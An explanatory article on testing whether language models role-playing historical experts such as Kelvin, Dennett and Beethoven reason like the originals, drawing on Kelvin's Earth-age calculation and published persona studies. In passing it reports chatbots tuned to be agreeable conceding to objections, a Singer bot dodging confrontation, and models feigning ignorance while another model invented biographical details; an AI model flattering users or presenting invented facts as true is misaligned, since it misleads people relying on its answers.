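# Measuring whether AI models role-playing historical experts reason like the originals

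## What it means to reason like a historical expert

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. Chatbots built on these models can answer as almost anyone, so a user can ask "Darwin" about inheritance or "Beethoven" about a sonata and get a fluent reply in the first person. The model is then playing a *persona*, a character it adopts because of instructions, examples or further training. *Persona fidelity* is how closely the persona's answers match what the real person said, believed or did.

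Fluent imitation is weak evidence that a model reasons like a historical expert. A model trained partly on modern textbooks can produce a sound modern answer, put it into Victorian sentences and attribute it to Darwin. The user then gets a *generic expert*, meaning a competent present-day specialist's answer under a historical name. The answer may be perfectly good, but it doesn't show how Darwin would have approached the problem. A reader who wanted to know that has no easy way of noticing the substitution, because the things a lay reader can check, the tone and the famous opinions, are also the easiest to get right.

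### How a model comes to play someone

The model takes a stretch of text, the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. A chatbot uses this loop to continue a script that begins with a description of a character, which the user doesn't see. If the character is a helpful assistant, the likely continuation is a helpful reply, and if he is a Glasgow professor of physics in 1862, it is whatever the training text makes probable from such a man.

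In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as a model playing a character, so that they can use words like "believes" about the character without attributing beliefs to the network. They qualify the metaphor because an actor studies a part in advance and the model does not. Their analogy is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and gives up, and the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because its answers only narrowed a set of candidates and never settled on one. On this account, characters work the same way. The model holds a "superposition" of possible characters consistent with the conversation so far, and each exchange narrows it.

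This means that the professor persona may have no fixed opinion on molten rock until somebody asks about it. The model generates the opinion as it answers, and may generate a different one the next time.

Shanahan and colleagues also distinguish the character from the simulator, which is the model together with the software that samples from it. They observe that the simulator's capacities are at least the sum of those of all the characters it can produce. This is the root of the difficulty with historical experts. They give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, so it names France as champions. It is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, and it doesn't have to feign ignorance of the later result because its training text doesn't include it. An ordinary model playing a physicist of 1862 does have to feign ignorance,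 because its training text covers everything since then, presumably including many accounts of where the physicist went wrong.

The role-play account describes base models, which have had only their first training on text. The paper that proposes it says it is unclear how far the account applies after the later training, with human or automated feedback, that developers give commercial chatbots. The account is also more a vocabulary than a finding. It explains why a model can play Kelvin at all, but not how well the model plays him.

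The important difference between the four main ways of making a persona is how they handle everything else the model has learned. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, and it leaves the network unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses such prompts for ten historical figures and five period types, giving each character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. *Retrieval* adds passages from chosen documents, such as the physicist's own papers, each time the model answers. This makes the right numbers available to the model but also removes nothing it has learned.

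*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so it does change the network. Who wrote the examples matters a good deal. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned on 300 questions and answers per persona and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write the answers in character, so the fine-tuned Darwin persona learns that model's impression of Darwin. The remaining option is a *period-trained model*, which is trained from the start only on text from before a chosen date. Later knowledge is then absent rather than just forbidden, provided the builders have prevented *leakage*, which is later information slipping into a model or test meant to exclude it.

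### Five things to compare with the original

In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) define persona fidelity by psychology and style, and distinguish it from correct recall of facts about the character. This definition suits an invented character who has little beyond a temperament, but it is too narrow for a scientist. A persona with Kelvin's temperament but not his understanding of physics would hardly count as Kelvin. An evaluation can compare at least five aspects of a historical expert: voice, knowledge boundary, beliefs, method and errors. These are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to reproduce, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the next.

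Voice is vocabulary, sentence shape and manner. It lies on the surface, there is usually plenty of authentic text to copy, and it most easily fools a judge. Many studies use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers. Li and colleagues tested how well such judges notice out-of-character replies, using personas based on personality traits rather than historical people. On a strict measure, GPT-5.4 got 97% of cases right when the reply was the opposite of the profile, such as a warm and accommodating reply for a disagreeable persona. It got about 45% right when the reply was a near miss, such as one written for some other trait. A modern physicist's answer in Kelvin's prose is the same kind of near miss.

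The *knowledge boundary* is the limit of what a person could have known at a given date. An *anachronism* is any fact, word or attitude from beyond that limit. A persona can write convincing period prose and still include a modern fact. The boundary depends on the date as well as the person. But a persona can stay within it by saying nothing. Refusing to discuss DNA would be correct for a persona of Darwin or of his gardener, so it doesn't show that the persona reasons like Darwin.

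Beliefs are what the person held true within that boundary, and people with the same boundary disagreed sharply. In 1862, Kelvin and the geologist Charles Lyell had the same science to draw on but held incompatible views of the Earth's heat. Sturgeon and colleagues built their test around this point. For each persona, they collected statements that the person would have endorsed but that are now known to be false, such as Darwin's belief that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They matched these by topic with other false statements that the person would have rejected too. A model that was only playing someone old-fashioned and mistaken would accept both lists.

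An expert's method is how they got from evidence to conclusions, including which quantities they thought worth measuring, which simplifications they allowed, and which objections they took seriously. Matching the expert's conclusions doesn't show that a model uses the same method, because those conclusions are widely published and the model can repeat them without reasoning its way to them. A better test is to change the problem. Kelvin calculated the Earth's age partly from underground temperatures, so a model that reasons as he did should reach a different age when given a different temperature, and that age should be the one his equations give.

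A model that uses a historical expert's method should often make the expert's errors too, since the same premises and steps lead to the same mistakes. But a model can recall a famous error without any of the reasoning behind it, or follow the reasoning closely and silently correct the weak step, as a competent modern specialist would do almost without thinking. An error is therefore most informative to an evaluator when the model also gives the expert's own reasons for it.

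### Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age

Suppose a user asks a persona of William Thomson, set in 1862, how old the Earth is and how he knows. No one has run this experiment, but it is a useful illustration because Thomson left a full record of his reasoning and because many people still misunderstand why his answer was wrong.

A persona of Thomson set in 1862 could make its first mistake by introducing itself as Lord Kelvin, a title he did not receive until 1892.

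Thomson's *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, read to the Royal Society of Edinburgh in April 1862, starts from the observation that wherever people had dug deep enough, the ground got warmer with depth, by about 1°F for every 50 feet. Heat must therefore be flowing outwards, and since the surface is not getting hotter from year to year, the Earth as a whole must be losing heat. If the planet began uniformly hot and has been cooling from the outside ever since, the temperature gradient can be used to calculate how long it has been cooling. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) explains this with a roast turkey moved straight from the oven to a freezer. After five minutes, the outer centimetre has cooled and the temperature rises steeply beneath the skin. After twenty minutes, the outer two centimetres have cooled and the rise is half as steep, so anyone who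 measured the gradient could work out when the turkey went into the freezer.

Joseph Fourier had supplied the mathematics in 1822. In a solid that conducts heat, the temperature *v* at depth *x* and time *t* obeys

∂v/∂t = κ ∂²v/∂x²

where κ, now known as the thermal diffusivity, measures how readily heat spreads through the material. Kelvin took a body at one temperature throughout, lowered its surface suddenly by an amount *T*, and held it there. Fourier's solution then makes the gradient at depth *x* equal to

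T/√(πκt) · e^(−x²/4κt)

At the surface *x* is zero and the exponential equals one, so the gradient there is G = T/√(πκt). Squaring and rearranging gives the age:

t = T²/(πκG²)

Kelvin put the temperature of melting rock at 7,000°F. He used 400 square feet a year for κ, a value he had derived from underground temperatures, and the commonly accepted 1°F per 50 feet, or 0.02°F per foot, for *G*. The numerator is 7,000², or 49,000,000, and the denominator is 3.1416 × 400 × 0.02², or about 0.503. Dividing gives 97.5 million years, which Kelvin published as 98 million. He also tried 10,000°F, which he thought extremely high, and got 200 million years.

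He did not put much weight on the single figure. Temperature and gradient both enter as squares, so modest doubts about either grow quickly. The observed gradients ran from 1/110 of a degree per foot to 1/15, and with the other numbers fixed the formula turns those into roughly 470 million and 9 million years. Kelvin wrote that "we are very ignorant" of how great heat alters the conductivity and specific heat of rock, and of how much heat rock gives up on solidifying, and he allowed wide limits accordingly. The Earth had probably solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago. A more recent date would leave more heat underground than observers found, and an older one would leave less than even the smallest gradient on record. (American Scientist gives the lower limit as 24 million, which is not the figure in the paper. An evaluator who took *ground truth*, the authentic material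 that answers are scored against, from the modern article would mark a correct persona wrong.)

Kelvin also foresaw the objection that the young Earth was a ball of liquid, not the uniformly hot solid he had assumed. He replied that currents would have stirred the rock while it was liquid. He then cited experiments by Bischof in which granite, slate and trachyte shrank by about 20% on freezing. A crust forming on such a melt would be heavier than the liquid below, so it would crack and sink. The fragments would pile up from the bottom until the globe was almost entirely solid and close to its melting temperature. Only then would the surface begin to cool, which is the condition the formula needs. This argument is important because it made conduction the only way for heat to move in his model.

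### Perry's objection and the modern figure

John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the flaw in 1894. After failing to persuade Kelvin in private, he published his criticism in *Nature* in 1895. He wrote that when friends had asked him to criticise the calculation, he had usually told them it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", so he challenged the assumptions instead.

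In Kelvin's model, the Earth's cooled outer skin keeps thickening, so the temperature gradient at the surface keeps falling. Perry saw that the skin would stop thickening if heat moved more easily in the deep interior than near the surface. His simplest version had a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a fluid that convection kept thoroughly mixed. The whole interior then supplies heat to the base of the lid, and the gradient stays steep for a very long time. According to American Scientist, Perry's calculation made the measured gradients consistent with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. He also argued that rock could be rigid over short times and still flow over very long ones.

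The modern estimate of the Earth's age is 4.54 billion years, with an uncertainty under 1%, according to *Age of the Earth*, a public account from the US Geological Survey. It is based on the decay of uranium to lead in meteorites and ancient ores.

Radioactivity thus supplied the date, but according to American Scientist, Kelvin's main error was neglecting every way heat can leave the Earth's interior except conduction. Stevenson (2010) reaches the same diagnosis in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*. A popular story instead blames Kelvin's ignorance of the heat produced by radioactive decay, but adding that heat to his calculation barely changes the answer. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only about the outer 100 kilometres, roughly 5% of the mantle's volume, so heat generated deeper would never have affected the surface temperature gradient he used. Better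 measurements don't correct the result either, since the best modern values for his inputs still give 24 to 96 million years.

### What a faithful answer would contain

With the paper and its later history in hand, one can say fairly exactly what to look for in an answer dated 1862.

| | Faithful to 1862 | Signs of a generic expert |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Blunt with geologists; mechanical comparisons, such as likening Lyell's self-renewing heat to a clock that winds itself | Antique phrasing aimed at nobody in particular |
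| Knowledge boundary | Fourier's theory, underground temperatures, Bischof's melted rocks | Radioactivity, drifting continents, the title "Lord Kelvin" |
| Beliefs | Solidification 20 to 400 million years ago; an interior more rigid than glass | Billions of years, or polite openness to them |
| Method | Age derived from the gradient, limits set by what observation rules out | "98 million" with no derivation |
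| Errors | Conduction as the only route for heat through the solid Earth, with Bischof's results as the reason | The same assumption singled out as the weak point |

An open mention of radioactivity is the most obvious sign of modern knowledge, and a decent system prompt will probably suppress it. A hint is more troublesome because it can fit the period and even sound like the modesty we would hope for in a great scientist. For example, the persona might give 98 million years and add that some undiscovered source of heat, perhaps in the rocks themselves, could one day overturn the estimate.

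### Real caveats and disguised hindsight

Kelvin did say something similar. His 1862 essay on the Sun, reprinted in *Popular Lectures and Addresses* (Thomson, 1889), ends by saying that people cannot count on sunlight for many million years more unless "sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". But this caveat concerns the Sun's future and does not qualify his estimate of the Earth's age.

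The physicist Ernest Rutherford helped to change how Kelvin's caveat is remembered. In 1904 he lectured on radioactive heat with the elderly Kelvin in the audience. By his own account, he escaped embarrassment by saying that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age "provided no new source of heat was discovered", at which Kelvin beamed. Rutherford told the story for years, and an article in American Scientist suggests that its charm probably did much to spread the mistaken explanation of Kelvin's error. A model trained on the anecdote could easily give the 1862 persona Rutherford's version of the caveat, and an evaluator who only half remembered Kelvin's "storehouse of creation" wording would mark it as authentic.

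In 1862, Kelvin granted that the heat escaping from the Earth might come from some internal process rather than from cooling, but the only candidate he could see was chemical combination. He called slow combustion creeping inwards everywhere beneath the surface "extremely improbable, although it cannot be pronounced to be absolutely impossible", and preferred to treat the Earth as a warm, chemically inert body. So a faithful persona may well bring up another source of heat, but it would name chemistry and dismiss the idea.

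Kelvin used convection in his argument, but only for the period when the rock was liquid. A persona that describes currents in the molten Earth is therefore following his reasoning, whereas one that suggests the solid interior might still be creeping is using Perry's argument. Kelvin was firm on this. In his 1897 address, *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, he quoted with approval his own note of 1865, which listed "internal fluidity" among the hypotheses that could not support the geologists' belief in a uniform and almost endless past.

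Kelvin's own later writing is another source of confusion. A reprint of *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* includes footnotes he added in 1883 and 1889, one of which suggests tidal friction as another possible source of internal heat. If a retrieval system uses that reprint, the 1862 persona acquires a caveat that Kelvin wrote twenty-one years later. His 1897 address creates a subtler problem. In it, he explained that he had picked 7,000°F as a deliberately high figure because he was anxious not to underestimate the Earth's age, but in 1862 he had called it close to what people generally assumed. Only the 1862 statement is safe evidence of what he was thinking at the time, or at least of what he was telling people.

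To tell Kelvin's real caveats from hindsight, it helps to check what a caveat is about, when Kelvin first made it, and how it affected his conclusion, since vocabulary won't distinguish them. His real doubts widened his estimate of the Earth's age only to 20 to 400 million years, and they concerned various matters that turned out to be irrelevant, such as the latent heat of molten rock. A persona drawing on hindsight instead doubts exactly the points where later science found the mistake, or where popular history says it did. A persona that is unsure only about unknown heat sources or a mobile interior, and untroubled by everything Kelvin actually worried about, deserves suspicion.

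Regenerating an answer several times gives some help in identifying which caveats a model has improvised. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the answers will vary a good deal if the model is making things up, and little if it is repeating something settled in its training. Caveats that change from one run to the next are therefore probably improvised. The test can't show that caveats that stay the same are accurate, because a model will also consistently repeat a myth that appears often enough in its training text.

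A sharper test would set the persona in 1895 and give it Perry's objection, because Kelvin's real reply survives, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*. Kelvin conceded nothing. Perry had supported one version of his argument by assuming that rock conducts heat much better when hot, by 75% for every 100°C. Kelvin answered with measurements by Robert Weber, in which basalt and marble hardly changed while rock salt, anhydrite and quartz conducted less. He never really engaged with the idea of a flowing interior. He then lowered his estimate instead of raising it, to about 24 million years, which *On the Age of the World*, an article in the *Geological Magazine* that year, reported with some dismay on behalf of geologists. By 1897 he was saying between 20 and 40 million, and probably much nearer 20.

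A chatbot playing a generic expert would very likely concede to Perry, because Perry was right and because companies tune their chatbots to be agreeable. A faithful Kelvin persona has to be as stubborn as Kelvin was, and to resist in the same way, by looking for data on hot rocks.

### When the faithful answer is the wrong one

The Earth is 4.54 billion years old, but a model faithfully role-playing Kelvin in 1862 would say about 98 million, which is too low by a factor of 46. No single answer here can be both faithful and accurate. A test that rewards correct answers will therefore mark down a perfect imitation of Kelvin and pass the generic expert. A user who wants to know how old the Earth is should also prefer the generic expert. Whether a famous name makes a model's answers more or less accurate has to be measured separately.

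A persona can also be wrong without being faithful to Kelvin. If it put the Earth's age at six thousand years, or defended Lyell's self-renewing heat, it would be about as inaccurate as anything Kelvin said but nothing like him. A good part of what Kelvin believed has also held up. The Earth does have a finite age and is losing heat, and American Scientist credits the long dispute with persuading geologists that they needed to estimate that age in numbers. An evaluator has to score the persona against what Kelvin had written by the date in question, and score its accuracy about the Earth separately.

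## The Dennett study: can readers tell the philosopher from the model?

Checking a persona against Kelvin's papers requires a full record of his reasoning and someone to read it. A quicker test is to mix the model's answers with the person's own and ask people who know the work to identify the real one. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) did this in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* with Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness, free will and whether machines can have minds. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on his writings, put the same ten questions to Dennett and the model, and asked 425 people to guess which answers were his.

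It helped a good deal that Dennett was alive, because he could comment on the results and write new answers that no model had trained on. Members of the team had already tried imitating Immanuel Kant, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. For Kant, as for Darwin or Kelvin, the only ground truth is the surviving text, and a modern model has probably trained on most of it already. The same has been true of Dennett since his death in 2024.

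### How the team built the quiz

The training material was 15 books and 269 articles, according to Schwitzgebel's retrospective blog post, *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025). GPT-3 was a plain text predictor with no built-in assistant character, so the team gave it the opening of an interview script, with a question followed by Dennett's name and a colon. The model then continued the script.

Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (2022) explains how the team chose the machine's answers. If Dennett's own reply ran to X words, they cut the model's text at the first full stop after X − 5 words. They discarded anything shorter, and anything containing the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett", and kept the first four answers that passed. About a third failed. They also made the quotation marks and dashes uniform, so that punctuation would not give the game away. (Schwitzgebel later found that he had miscounted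 the length of three answers, though dropping those questions would not have changed the result much.)

Nobody selected the answers for quality, and some of the forty were poor. One reader of the post pointed out that an expert could have made the quiz far harder by picking the best quarter of the machine's answers. Schwitzgebel agreed that scores would probably have fallen, but he doubted they would have fallen to chance level.

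A model fine-tuned on fifteen books might simply repeat passages from them. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* (Strasser, 2023) describes a check with the plagiarism detector Turnitin. It found 5% overall similarity between the model's answers and its comparison texts, which included Dennett's, and flagged no passage as similar to the training material. A separate search for matching strings of words found only stock phrases of analytic philosophy.

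### The scores

| Judges | Number | Questions each | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 5 | 1.2 (24%) |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 10 | 4.8 (48%) |
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 10 | 5.1 (51%) |

With one real answer among five, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The online participants did barely better, despite a $1 bonus for getting three right. The team told them only that one answer came from "a well known philosopher", without naming Dennett. Among the blog readers, 57% reported graduate degrees in philosophy, and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett.

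Schwitzgebel and Strasser predicted that the experts would get at least 80% of the questions right. No expert got all ten right, one got nine, and most got between three and eight.

With five options, guessing would give a score of 20%, so the experts' 51% is well above chance. To estimate how they would do with only two options, suppose that each answer gives the judge a noisy impression of how much it resembles Dennett, that real answers score higher on average by *d* standard deviations, and that the judge picks the highest. A score of 51% then implies a *d* of about 1.05, and the same judge would choose correctly between one real answer and one machine answer about 77% of the time. This conversion is rough because it treats the machine answers as equally good, but it gives a fairer idea of how well the experts could discriminate. On a five-point scale of resemblance to Dennett, they also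 rated his answers higher, at 3.5 on average compared with 2.3 for the machine's. They could usually tell that a machine answer was less like him, but each question had four machine answers, and often at least one seemed more like Dennett than his own answer did.

### Where the experts went wrong

Of the 25 experts, 20 identified Dennett's answer to the easiest question and 5 identified his answer to the hardest, which asked whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that smart machines don't have beliefs, because they aren't autonomous agents and can't act on beliefs, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Eleven experts chose a machine answer that said some robots already have beliefs and cited the work of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. Eight chose another, which treated a chess computer's internal representations as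 a kind of fiction.

The experts had good grounds for this. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was famous for arguing that having beliefs just means being something whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The best way to predict a chess program's moves is to suppose, for example, that it believes its queen is in danger and wants to save it, so by this standard the program has beliefs. Dennett also liked to mention Brooks's robots.

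Schwitzgebel has given two slightly different explanations. In 2022 he reported that Dennett wished he had added another sentence, because he still regarded chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs of a sort. In the 2025 post he emphasised instead that Dennett had grown more sceptical about AI late in life, and suggested that the machine's answer was arguably truer to the body of Dennett's work. On both explanations, experts lost marks for choosing an answer that fit what Dennett had said for most of his career.

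A model fine-tuned on Dennett's life's work represents him at no particular date, or at several, which is the same difficulty that Kelvin's changing estimates raised. One of the model's answers to the question about free will described his book *Freedom Evolves*, published in 2003, as due to appear next year. An expert could rule that answer out by remembering the publication date, without considering the philosophy.

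The free will question also misled experts, and it is more useful for judging reasoning. Dennett made a small argument that used the act of asking as evidence: by asking for reasons and considering whether they persuade you, you are already exercising a freedom you would hate to lose. Eleven of the 25 experts, who knew Dennett's work, instead chose a machine answer that called the question huge and complex and noted that there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Dennett was a compatibilist, someone who thinks free will can exist even if prior causes determine everything we do. Distinguishing types of freedom is a standard compatibilist move, but almost any competent philosopher might do it, so these experts chose a generic answer over Dennett's own.

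### From a wrong guess to a claim about reasoning

The Dennett study could not have shown that models replicate philosophical reasoning convincingly, even for non-specialists, because the answers contained so little reasoning. The team cut every machine answer to roughly the length of Dennett's, a short paragraph, which leaves room for a position and a turn of phrase, and occasionally for one step of an argument. *From Text to Discovery*, a 2026 review of language models in research, nevertheless takes the result as evidence that models can "convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning", particularly for non-specialists, though it adds that the differences professionals notice reveal limits.

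Dennett had also published at length on most of what the team asked him, so the model could repeat his conclusions without his method, much as a Kelvin persona can recite 98 million years. A wrong guess shows only that a particular judge, given a few sentences, found nothing in the machine's answer that ruled it out. It is evidence about voice and belief, and says next to nothing about method. (Listening tests of imitation Bach have the same gap between the product and how someone made it.)

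Correct guesses aren't much evidence about how the model reasons either. One blog reader noticed partway through that the real Dennett used first names for people he knew, whereas the model used surnames. A better model could use first names too without reasoning any more like Dennett. Schwitzgebel thought in 2025 that the model had captured Dennett's content better than his style and lacked his wit, so some of the experts' correct guesses presumably came from the jokes. The jokes weren't a reliable guide, though. Another reader mistook Dennett's closing remark on free will, that anyone without it would have to be institutionalised, for GPT-3 drifting off the subject.

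"We didn't create another Daniel Dennett," Schwitzgebel told Vice. He insisted that the quiz was not a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. He had "no doubt" that experts would soon have realised the model wasn't Dennett if they had been allowed a long exchange with it.

Dennett thought most of the model's answers were "pretty good", though a few were nonsense or got nothing about his views right. A few of the best said things he "would sign on to without further ado". His judgment is better evidence than the experts' guesses of whether the answers matched his beliefs, but it concerns his conclusions, not how he reached them. He also called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted legislation against some uses of such systems.

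Readers taking the quiz could not challenge the model's answers. In the 2025 post, Schwitzgebel relays Aaron Zimmerman's suggestion that Dennett had changed his mind about robots by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. Researchers could test this by putting a new objection to both the person and the model, then comparing which claims each gives up or defends.

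### Public figures on *Question Time*

Most people who meet an imitation know far less about its subject than Dennett's experts did. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, *PLOS One*, 2026) tested how such people respond to imitations. The researchers took 520 answers by 112 panellists from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer an audience's questions. For each answer, they had GPT-4 Turbo write an imitation of about 200 words in a conversational tone. They gave the model the question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, but nothing else about the person.

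A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers in June 2024, without knowing that a machine had written any of them. When people saw one answer at a time, they rated the imitations as more authentic, relevant and coherent than the real ones. The effect size *r*, for which 0 means no tendency either way and 1 means that every difference favours the same side, was 0.55 for authenticity, 0.82 for relevance and 0.84 for coherence. When people compared the two answers side by side, the effects for relevance and coherence were similar, at 0.79 and 0.87, but the effect for authenticity fell to 0.28. The effect for authenticity was also smaller, at 0.25, when people saw a single answer with the panellist's biography.

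The comparison was uneven because the researchers compared transcripts of panellists speaking live on television with composed prose. They ruled out length and spelling errors as explanations, but accepted that other features of the design might matter.

In their 2024 preprint, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues also ran a control in which they attributed real answers to randomly chosen panellists who had not given them. On a scale from −2 to 2, average authenticity ratings were 0.65 for the imitations, 0.46 for the real answers, and 0.09 for the real answers under the wrong name. Raters therefore paid some attention to who was supposed to be speaking, but not much, since they still rated the misattributed answers as very slightly authentic.

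In this part of the study, the raters had read the same Wikipedia paragraph that was in the model's prompt, so an answer built to fit that paragraph will look right to them. The panellist's actual opinion that evening may not follow from it. Raters in another part of the study judged about half the pairs to differ in content. The researchers examined 50 of those pairs and found 13 in which the model took a different position from the real person. They extrapolate this to roughly 13% of all the imitations, and raters had no way to penalise it.

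In 14 of the 50 pairs, only the model answered the question. Viewers may well prefer a panellist who answers, but real politicians evade questions, and a faithful persona of an evasive politician would too. Judges who don't know the person's views fall back on general merits such as coherence and relevance, which a generic expert also has. They also miss differences in manner that are easy to measure. The real speakers used phrases like "I think" much more often, and the imitations reused the words of the question much more, yet the judges still rated the model's answers higher.

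It is unclear how much knowing the speakers would have helped. Among raters who said they were familiar with the panellist, the scores looked much the same and the difference between real and imitation was no longer significant, but this result is based on only 48 real answers and 60 imitations. The gap between 24% and 51% in the Dennett quiz is better evidence that knowledge helps, at least when raters know the person's ideas rather than vaguely remember him from television.

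### Expert judges and better imitations

Expertise may keep a judge from being fooled by a crude imitation but not by a good one. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and trained writers to produce passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing favoured the human passages for stylistic fidelity by about six to one, while 516 general readers had no preference and hardly agreed with one another. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the trained readers chose its passages about 74% of the time and the general readers about 80%.

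In that contest, though, the model competed against another imitator, not against Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie. The result shows that a fine-tuned model can beat a skilled human at pastiche, but the contest didn't test whether readers could tell the model's writing from the author's own.

Experts can also disagree about what authentic writing looks like. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), two experts tried to separate genuine Victorian prose from generated passages. One caught every fake, partly because the fakes were a little clearer and more concrete than Victorian writing tends to be. The other accepted 40% of them, calling one "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian". Between them, they also rejected a passage by Trollope as bad mimicry and one by Dickens for the phrase "brick-and-mortar". The expert thought the phrase was a modern anachronism, but it was used in the nineteenth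 century.

### Since GPT-3

The Dennett result no longer shows what current models can do. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Schwitzgebel's confidence that a long conversation would expose the machine is less convincing now. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that people in live text chats judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona, and much less often without them. Passing as Dennett to people who know Dennett is harder than passing as a human, though, and no published study seems to have repeated the quiz with a current model and a living thinker.

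Newer models do not necessarily imitate individuals well. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six recent models samples of reviews by 100 Amazon customers and asked them to write more in the same style. Software that compares writing styles could distinguish most models' imitations from the customers' own reviews. Gemini 3 Pro scored best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than people repeat themselves. The fine-tuned GPT-3 gave some poor answers, but it wrote new sentences.

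Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built e-Schwitz, a replica of him, argues that any such system trades fidelity against novelty, because a perfectly faithful one would only quote its subject and one with too much novelty could be anybody. Reasoning appears mostly in the novel answers, which are hard to evaluate because there is no text to check them against and the person may not be around to ask.

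The philosopher Matti Häyry interviewed a chatbot version of Peter Singer, the moral philosopher known for his arguments about animals, and then showed Singer the answers. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (2025), Häyry found the answers close to what he would expect from Singer, whom he knows personally, except that the bot tended to avoid confrontation at some crucial points. Singer had the same impression. The bot's builder, replying in BMJ's *Is that what I think like?* (2025), called it a persona that he and Singer were constructing together, and "in a way it's also a portrait". This was a single interview by someone who knew he was talking to a machine, so it is weak evidence about how good the bot is. But Häyry could follow an argument through several exchanges, which Dennett's judges could not do, and a Kelvin persona that gave way to Perry would show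 the same fault he noticed. Singer is known for following arguments to conclusions that many people find offensive, so a version of him that backs off at the crucial points changes his argument as well as his tone.

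## Newton, Beethoven and questions from outside their time

Unlike Peter Singer, who could judge his chatbot's answers, Newton and Beethoven can't assess theirs. Researchers studying dead figures have therefore often used a test that needs no expert. They ask the persona about something from after the person's time and check whether its answer shows knowledge of it. The right answer is rarely in dispute, since Beethoven, for example, could not have known the programming language Python.

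### Training a small model to be Beethoven

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) thought a system prompt couldn't convey enough about a person's life. They wanted a model to learn from the character's experiences instead. Because there are no transcripts of experiences such as Beethoven's childhood, they had another language model generate them.

They began with a profile of each person, normally a Wikipedia page. They gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, one piece of the profile at a time and asked it for 20 scenes likely to have happened in that part of the person's life, each described only by a place and a brief background. GPT-3.5 then expanded each scene into a script with about a dozen speeches. Beethoven's scripts included his thoughts as well as his speech, but only speech for the other characters. This produced about 1,600 scenes for Beethoven, or 663,000 words,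 and a similar number for Newton. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, for each of nine characters. The others included Socrates, Cleopatra, Martin Luther King and Lord Voldemort.

The Dennett model was trained on Dennett's own books, whereas the Beethoven model was trained on GPT-3.5's elaboration of an encyclopaedia article. GPT-3.5 made up details that the article lacked. Asked about his parents, the Beethoven model described a father who beat him for mistakes and a mother who had worked as a seamstress during his early years in Vienna. The real Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues describe this answer as "closer to an actual human" than the other models' replies because of the feeling in the part about his father.

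The ordinary scenes add memories but don't remove anything LLaMA already knew, so the team also wrote "protective" scenes. In these, a stranger keeps asking the character about things outside his life or era, and the character is baffled or annoyed. Fewer than 100 per character were enough to change the model's behaviour. When an interviewer asked for a quicksort (a standard way of putting a list in order) in Python, the Beethoven trained without protective scenes answered, while the one trained with them asked what the question meant. The paper calls this "knowledge forgetting", but it also describes the characters as "pretending to be unaware", which is more accurate because the scenes teach a model to give a confused reply, and there is no reason to think they erase what it knows about Python.

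### The interviews and their judge

The team put 1,307 questions to the characters. They asked 857 of them singly and the rest in longer conversations, where ChatGPT played a curious visitor who pressed for details. GPT-3.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions:

- memorisation, or correct and detailed facts about the character
- values
- personality, including manner of speech
- hallucination, which here means showing knowledge the character should lack
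- stability over a long conversation

The average of the five was the character's "believability".

The trained characters beat Alpaca and Vicuna on every dimension except values, and roughly matched ChatGPT, a much larger model. Alpaca and Vicuna are general assistants built on the same LLaMA model as the trained characters, and were given a written description of the character. The weakness on values is plausible, since the trained Voldemort named *The Wizard of Oz* as his favourite film and said it reminded him of his journey to find his true home. But Shao and colleagues suspected that their characters also lost marks for giving shorter answers, which would be a fault in the judge.

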